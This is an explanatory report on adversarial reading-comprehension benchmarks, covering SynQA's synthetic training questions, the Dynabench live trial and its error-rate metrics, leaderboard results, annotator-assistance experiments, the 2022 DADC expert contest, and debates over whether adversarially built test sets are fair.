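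Filtering, relabelling and adding many more questions closed most of that gap. The best combination dropped the answer finder's low-confidence answers and then applied the six-model vote. With synthetic data alone, RoBERTa practically matched the human-trained copy on SQuAD. It stayed 2.2 F1 points behind on the BiDAF set, 6.6 on the BERT set and 8.3 on the RoBERTa set, with the largest gap where the human questions were hardest. The synthetic data still depended on human work, since BART had been trained on the human questions and the relabelling models had been trained on human data.

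### SynQA

The final model, SynQA, is a RoBERTa trained first on the 314,811 synthetic questions and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. This order worked slightly better than mixing all the data together. Training on the human-written answers last can also correct some of what the model learned from bad synthetic ones. The researchers later released an ELECTRA version trained in the same order. It scores 94.8 F1 on SQuAD, according to its Hugging Face page (*mbartolo/electra-large-synqa*).

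SynQA had a higher F1 than a RoBERTa trained only on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, with 76.0 against 73.9 on the BiDAF set, 68.3 against 64.8 on the BERT set and 58.0 against 53.1 on the RoBERTa set. These are averages over six runs, and SynQA's scores had a standard deviation of one to two points. SynQA also did better on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, which is reassuring because Kaushik and colleagues had found that adversarial training often hurt performance on those datasets.

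A larger variant, SynQA with extra passages, trained on another 1.5 million synthetic questions about the added Wikipedia passages before the human data. It scored 76.2, 68.9 and 57.8 on the three sets, almost the same as SynQA without the extra passages, despite using nearly six times as much synthetic data.

### The live trial

All of these tests use questions that people wrote against older models. A model could score better on them and still have weaknesses that a person would find within minutes. The researchers therefore ran a trial on Dynabench in which crowdworkers tried to fool four versions of RoBERTa: SynQA, SynQA with extra passages, one trained on SQuAD, and one trained on both SQuAD and AdversarialQA.

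Software assigned each worker to one of the four models effectively at random, using a scrambled version of the worker's ID, and did not show them which model it was. After a training phase, each worker asked questions in batches of five, up to 50 in total, so that a few busy people would not dominate the results. Workers earned 20 cents per question, plus 50 cents for each one that the model got wrong and that passed a later check. Across the four groups, 135 workers wrote 3,092 questions, some of which went into a later Dynabench round.

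An expert checked every question that appeared to have fooled a model. The researchers read a sample of 50 of the other questions, found them all valid, and so didn't check the rest. These checks make the trial's labels much more reliable than those of AdversarialQA's training questions.

The simplest measure of the result is the validated model error rate:

vMER = 100 × confirmed model errors / all questions asked

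The trouble is that a productive annotator counts for more than someone who stops after five questions. Suppose one person writes 50 questions and finds 5 errors, and another writes 5 and finds 2. Together they have 7 errors in 55 questions, so the vMER is 12.7%. That is close to the first person's own rate of 10%, though the second person fooled the model 40% of the time. To prevent this, the researchers calculated the rate for each annotator separately and took the average, which they called the macro-averaged vMER:

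mvMER = (vMER of annotator 1 + … + vMER of annotator *n*) / *n*

In the example, the mvMER is (10 + 40) / 2, or 25%. Because the mvMER treats annotators equally, someone with five questions can move the average as much as someone with fifty, so chance affects the result more.

| RoBERTa trained on | Annotators | Questions | mvMER | F1 on RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33 | 705 | 20.7% | 26.4 |
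| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 40 | 798 | 17.6% | 53.1 |
| The same, after synthetic questions (SynQA) | 32 | 820 | 8.8% | 58.0 |
| The same, with extra passages | 30 | 769 | 12.3% | 57.8 |

Synthetic data halved the error rate, from 17.6% to 8.8%. Workers facing SynQA earned fewer bonuses but still wrote more questions, about 26 each compared with 20 for the group facing the model without synthetic data. They may have put less effort into each one.

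Even the RoBERTa trained only on SQuAD did much better in this trial than in "Beat the AI", where workers beat it in 44.0% of their attempts. That figure included questions that later checks would have rejected, and workers in the trial had less need to fool the model because an easy question still paid 20 cents. So the percentages are only comparable between models tested under the same rules.

### Two results that don't fit

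Adding AdversarialQA to the training data doubled RoBERTa's F1 on the RoBERTa set, from 26.4 to 53.1, but lowered the live error rate by only 3.1 points. Adding synthetic questions raised the F1 by only another 4.9 points but lowered the error rate by 8.8 points, so the F1 gains were a poor guide to how easily people could fool the model. SynQA with extra passages was easier to fool than plain SynQA, despite having trained on far more questions.

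Both gaps, of 3.1 and 3.5 points, may be due to chance. The paper gives standard deviations for its F1 scores but no confidence intervals for the trial, and each group had only 30 to 40 annotators. The uncertainty of an mvMER depends on how much the annotators' individual rates vary, and these gaps would pass the usual 95% test only if those rates had a standard deviation below about 7 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 8.5 points for someone who writes 20 questions against a model that fails on 17.6% of them, and about 6 points for someone who writes 25 against SynQA. Differences in skill add to that, as does the extra variation from people who wrote only a handful of questions.

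The finding that the error rate halved is much safer. It would pass the same test if the standard deviation was below about 19 points, which is likely but not certain.

The small effect of AdversarialQA also has a possible explanation other than chance. A RoBERTa trained on SQuAD scores very low on the RoBERTa set because workers wrote those questions to beat such a model, so a model trained differently has a lot to gain. The set has no questions designed to find any new mistakes the different training introduces, whereas a person in a live trial can look for whatever mistakes the model makes now. The same pool of workers also wrote the training and test questions under the same rules, so RoBERTa could learn writing habits that the trial's annotators didn't share. The doubled F1 therefore probably overstates how much harder the model had become to fool, though the trial may understate it.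 If annotators' rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the true effect could be anything from a 4-point rise in the error rate to a 10-point fall.

The variant with extra passages most likely did worse in the trial by chance. The 1.5 million questions on unfamiliar text may have contained more errors than the smaller set, but other tests show no sign that this hurt the model. The variant and SynQA had nearly identical scores on AdversarialQA. *Models in the Loop* also reports results on AddSent and AddOneSent, two older tests that insert a misleading sentence into a SQuAD passage. SynQA scored 86.0 and 89.0 F1 on them, and the variant scored 87.1 and 90.1.

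The same results suggest that the synthetic questions do not help every model. Adding them raised RoBERTa's score on AddSent from 83.4 to 86.0, but ELECTRA's fell slightly, from 86.1 to 85.7. ELECTRA was already more robust and may have had less to learn from them. Bartolo and colleagues warn in *Models in the Loop* that useful synthetic examples may not transfer to other models or later rounds, and that leaving people out limits the variety of the questions.

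In that later study, workers tried to fool an ELECTRA version of SynQA, and those writing without suggestions succeeded on only 1.86% of their questions. The researchers attributed the drop from 8.8% mainly to ELECTRA's greater robustness and to stricter validation. The 1.86% is a plain vMER and the 8.8% is averaged over annotators, so the two numbers aren't quite the same measure. Even so, confirmed errors had become so rare that collecting adversarial data was even more expensive than when the group turned to machine-written questions to save money.

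## How the Dynabench rounds fared, 2020 to 2026

Dynabench's founders planned to keep its question answering task difficult by starting a new round whenever models did well on the last one. AdversarialQA became round 1. In round 2, annotators wrote questions against a RoBERTa model that had already trained on SQuAD and the round 1 questions, so they had to find mistakes it still made after that training.

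By April 2021 the two rounds contained 36,406 questions, with a validated model error rate (vMER) of 33.74%, according to Kiela and colleagues. They don't explain how they counted round 1, so the size and difficulty of round 2 can't be worked out from these figures. AdversarialQA kept only questions that had fooled a model, and validators never saw most of them, so it has no obvious vMER. Question answering had the fewest rounds of Dynabench's four original tasks. The hate speech task and the task of deciding whether one text follows from another each had four.

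The founders didn't think marking a single span was representative of question answering, even when the answer comes from a given passage. They wanted to add longer and more complex passages, questions with no answer, yes/no answers, answers in several pieces, and answers that are numbers or dates or come from the question itself. A year later the format had hardly changed. Kovatchev (2022), in *Questions about the DADC shared task*, asked the organisers of a contest on the platform whether an answer could combine several parts of a passage. Bartolo replied that it still had to be one continuous span, and that they planned to expand on this. The contest's rules also excluded yes/no questions and required exactly one valid answer in the passage, which ruled out unanswerable questions. It is unclear whether any of the extensions were added later.

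### The leaderboard

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a leaderboard to which developers upload the model itself instead of a file of its answers. The platform runs every model on the same data and hardware. Developers can't report only their best results, and the platform can test an old model on a new round without asking anyone to find it.

The question answering leaderboard averaged each model's F1 on SQuAD's validation questions and AdversarialQA's test questions, weighting the two equally. ELECTRA, DeBERTa and ALBERT are transformers that were not used to collect AdversarialQA.

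| Model | F1 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.25 | 45.92 |
| ELECTRA | 76.07 | 45.79 |
| RoBERTa | 69.67 | 42.54 |
| ALBERT | 68.63 | 41.74 |
| BERT | 57.14 | 36.07 |
| BiDAF | 53.48 | 33.96 |
| A program that returns the whole passage | 5.99 | 15.47 |

The overall score gives half its weight to F1 and an eighth each to speed, memory use, fairness (whether answers stay the same when names or genders in the text change) and robustness (whether they stay the same when the text has typos or is paraphrased). Ma and colleagues converted the other four measures into F1 points before weighting them, using rates estimated from the differences between the models. The overall score ranked the models in the same order as F1 alone.

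*Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reports that by April 2022 an ELECTRA version of SynQA, the model trained on machine-written questions, led with an F1 of 82.66. The score is that high because SQuAD makes up half of it. On AdversarialQA alone, the model scored 77.6 on the BiDAF set, 71.5 on the BERT set and 63.2 on the RoBERTa set. It was within a point of the human score on the BiDAF set and more than ten points below it on the RoBERTa set.

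Few outsiders seem to have competed. The Dynabench team uploaded eight of the ten entries that Thrush and colleagues show, and Bartolo uploaded one. The remaining entry scored 52.75, slightly below BiDAF. The platform as a whole was busier, with 589 uploaded models and 24 tasks, some of them private.

### Suggestions for annotators

Crowdworkers spent about 81 minutes writing questions for each confirmed mistake by a model this strong. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues tried to reduce that time by giving workers a writing assistant. A worker highlighted an answer in the passage and could then request a question from BART, the text generator used to create SynQA's training data. The worker could accept the question, edit it, ask for another or ignore it.

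The researchers varied what BART had learned from (SQuAD, AdversarialQA or both) and how the software picked which of its questions to show:

- the questions that BART itself rated most likely
- the questions where the answer from the model in the loop overlapped least with the intended answer
- the questions where the model in the loop was least confident

Picking questions that the model got wrong also brings in broken ones. The researchers expected this, but hoped that workers would find it easier to fix a flawed question that was hard for the model than to improve a good one that was easy. In some versions the software suggested the answer as well as the question. There were 18 versions with suggestions and two without, and each of the 20 produced 2,000 validated questions on Wikipedia passages that SQuAD doesn't use.

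The table compares the two versions without suggestions to two of the most successful versions. In the latter two, BART had been trained on AdversarialQA and the software also suggested answers. The last three columns give the F1 of an ELECTRA model trained on the resulting questions. The MRQA figure is again the average over its twelve datasets.

| Version of the task | Median time per question | vMER | BERT set | RoBERTa set | MRQA |
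|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model to beat, no suggestions | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Model to beat, no suggestions | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Model to beat, likeliest questions | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Model to beat, questions it got wrong | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The paper's abstract reports a speed-up of over 30% and a fivefold increase in the rate of fooling the model. The best speed-up and the best fooling rate come from different versions, but the version in the last row nearly achieved both. Workers using it took 28% less time per question than those without suggestions and fooled the model five times as often. The time per confirmed mistake fell from 81 minutes to 11.

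It's less clear that the questions were better for training. The gains in the table are on parts of AdversarialQA, and BART had learned to write questions from AdversarialQA, so some of the improvement may just come from the assistant reproducing that dataset's style. On the BiDAF set and on MRQA, none of the 18 versions with suggestions produced questions as useful for training as those people wrote against the model without help. The version in the last row fooled the model most often of the four in the table, yet its questions gave a lower MRQA score than those from the unassisted workers, who rarely fooled it. Kaushik's randomised study had similarly found that questions that fooled the model made worse training data than a random sample of the attempts.

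The assistant also changes what an error rate measures. In one version, workers were not asked to fool the model, but they saw suggested questions that the assistant had picked because the model answered them incorrectly. These workers' questions fooled the model 4.02% of the time, more than twice the rate for workers who tried to fool it without suggestions.

### What experts could do

The question answering contest at the 2022 DADC Workshop had a track for question writers as well as one for training data. Each team in the question-writing track submitted 100 questions, on new passages, against the best model on the platform. According to the workshop, teams could practise on the same model beforehand and skip passages they didn't like, but they couldn't withdraw a question. An expert was to check the submissions, and the team with the highest vMER would win.

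The event's page, *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), shows that three teams presented their work. Two of them published reports, both about writing questions. *longhorns at DADC 2022*, by Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), reports that a team of twelve planned its questions systematically around linguistic phenomena and finished first with an error rate of 62%. That result still awaited validation when the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) appeared. The proceedings contain no overview of the contest and no report on the training-data track.

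Even if validation removed a third of the successes, the rate would still be above 40%. The crowdworkers in *Models in the Loop* had a rate of 1.86%, probably against the same model, since the ELECTRA version of SynQA led the leaderboard both times. Kiela and colleagues had predicted that expert linguists would find far more mistakes than crowdworkers and would become essential as models improved.

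Time explains a lot of the difference. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) report that three people with postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language technology spent nearly 30 hours of combined working time on their 100 questions. That is about 18 minutes per question, compared with one minute for the crowdworkers. Someone working alone needed 26 minutes for each question that fooled the model, while three people working together needed 74 minutes of combined time, partly because they disagreed about what would work. The success rate in solo sessions also rose with practice, from zero in the first to 61% in the fourth. So the 1.86% mostly reflected how many mistakes a paid crowdworker finds in a minute, and was a poor guide to how many the model had left.

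The model handled names and dates well, even when a passage contained several names that could have misled it. It did worse when a question asked both "what" and "why", or when the answer depended on separate parts of the passage. The team thought many of its successful questions were unnatural and probably not much use for real applications, and suggested that future platforms rate questions for naturalness.

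The scoring threshold from "Beat the AI", under which a model wins if its answer has an F1 above 40, also affected Romero Diaz and colleagues. The software credited them with 47 successes. They judged two of these to be their own mistakes, and ten other questions to be real model mistakes that the software had missed. For example, when asked "What was Eric Fellner working on?", the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the right answer was a sequel to that film. Leaving out the article, the right answer has six words, including all four of the model's, so the F1 is 80 and the model wins.

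Another question asked when a walkway was open only to pedestrians. The model gave a closing time of 3:30 pm instead of 6:00 pm and still scored 53, because the threshold doesn't distinguish trivial words from words that change the answer. Teams in the contest could flag such cases for the validator. Crowdworkers on "Beat the AI" couldn't and lost the attempt, so AdversarialQA probably has too few questions where the model's answer was nearly right.

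### Whether the test is fair

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly but miss different ones. A test made from the first model's ten mistakes gives that model zero and the other full marks, although they are equally good. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn that a developer could therefore climb the Dynabench leaderboard by building a model that makes different mistakes from the model in the loop, even if it doesn't make fewer. They suggest deliberately avoiding the text that the model in the loop was trained on as one way to do this.

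Bowman and Dahl also object that this method leaves gaps in coverage, because annotators looking for mistakes stop asking about whatever the model already does well. If the model handles dates perfectly, few date questions end up in the test set, and a later model that is very bad with dates can score well. AdversarialQA's shortage of dates, names and numbers is consistent with this. Bowman and Dahl would rather keep ordinary test sets and make them harder, larger and more carefully checked.

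Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for the effect in practice. Most of their experiments replaced annotators with software that trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each question, removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few easy ones were left. They did this with 18 models on four datasets. When they ranked the models on the remaining questions, nearly every model fell several places on the test it had helped filter, and none rose. On the two datasets where the researchers could check, human annotators had also disagreed more often about the remaining questions.

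Phang and colleagues have weaker evidence on AdversarialQA. They trained a range of models on SQuAD and tested them on the three sets. Every model scored lower on sets built with a stronger model in the loop, and better models still tended to score higher. The sets seemed slightly harder for the model in the loop than for others, but they could check this only for BERT and RoBERTa, and they draw no firm conclusion. They advise against using the model in the loop to measure how difficult a dataset is.

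Kiela and colleagues anticipated much of this. They propose putting several models with different designs and random seeds in the loop, so that a question has to exploit a weakness the models share. They also propose testing on every round and on good ordinary datasets, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds. If a new model forgets how to handle dates, testing on an older round or an ordinary dataset should reveal it. They concede that nothing guarantees fairness to future models, but argue that current models, as a group, are probably a good enough substitute for them.

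This is a reasonable answer, but the question answering task followed only part of it. The leaderboard combined AdversarialQA with SQuAD, but Round 2 had a single RoBERTa in the loop, while the fourth round of the text-inference task used two models with different designs. Using several models would also do little for coverage, since annotators would still avoid testing skills that all the models have. The ordinary dataset would have to cover those skills, and SQuAD was by then too easy to separate good models.

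The bias probably exaggerated some gaps on the leaderboard without changing the order much. DeBERTa and ELECTRA scored more than six points higher than RoBERTa, which had been in the loop for a third of AdversarialQA. But Ma and colleagues found that the rankings across Dynabench's tasks roughly matched those on SuperGLUE, an ordinary benchmark. RoBERTa also scored higher than ALBERT, which had never been in the loop.

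A live trial like SynQA's largely avoids the problem, and Bowman and Dahl accept such trials as a supplement to ordinary tests. In a talk at the 2022 workshop, Bowman said adversarial collection was useful for producing training data and finding weaknesses. He objected to keeping the questions as a fixed test for future models, which is how researchers use AdversarialQA.

### The task since 2022

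It is unclear whether the later rounds were ever released as a dataset. According to the May 2024 version of the Hugging Face dataset card, the data spans multiple rounds, but the card describes only round 1. This is weak evidence that no later rounds were released, because the card was badly out of date. It still listed RoBERTa's F1 of 64.35 as the current result, although SynQA had passed that in 2021.

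The status of the leaderboard is uncertain too. In September 2025 the project's site, AdversarialQA, still carried an instruction for researchers to submit their models' answers to the "live" Dynabench leaderboard. This doesn't show that the leaderboard still worked, or that it accepted new models under MLCommons, the non-profit that took over the platform.

The site publishes the test questions without their answers, so a researcher who can't use the leaderboard has to score a model on the validation questions, whose answers are public. Developers may have accidentally trained their models on those questions as part of a large collection of web text.

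It is also unclear how language models from 2025 and 2026 score on AdversarialQA. They are much more capable than the models of 2022, so the old leaderboard is no guide to their scores. Any new score would need careful interpretation for two reasons.

The training questions are public, under a licence that allows reuse. Developers often teach chatbots to follow instructions with large collections of existing datasets, and AdversarialQA is easy to add to one. Training on it doubled RoBERTa's F1 on the RoBERTa set, so a model that has seen these questions isn't comparable with one that hasn't. A model trained on them may even score above people without reading better than they do. Bowman and Dahl point out that a model can learn from training data which answer annotators usually give, while a person taking the test gives their own.

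The other reason is that chatbots write their answers instead of marking a span. One question on the dataset card asks what alcohols, ethers and esters have in common besides oxygen, and the reference answer is "organic compounds". A chatbot that replies "They are all organic compounds" is right, but its exact match is zero and its F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 5), or 57%. A longer explanation would score lower. The 2021 leaderboard may already have shown this effect. "Unrestricted T5", a version of the text-generating model T5, scored 28.80 there, about half of BERT's score, although T5 beat BERT on Dynabench's text-inference and sentiment tasks.

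Telling a chatbot to copy the shortest answer from the passage would remove most of this penalty. Having a person or a second model judge whether each answer is correct would be fairer to the chatbot, but its score could not be compared with the F1 scores from 2020 to 2022.
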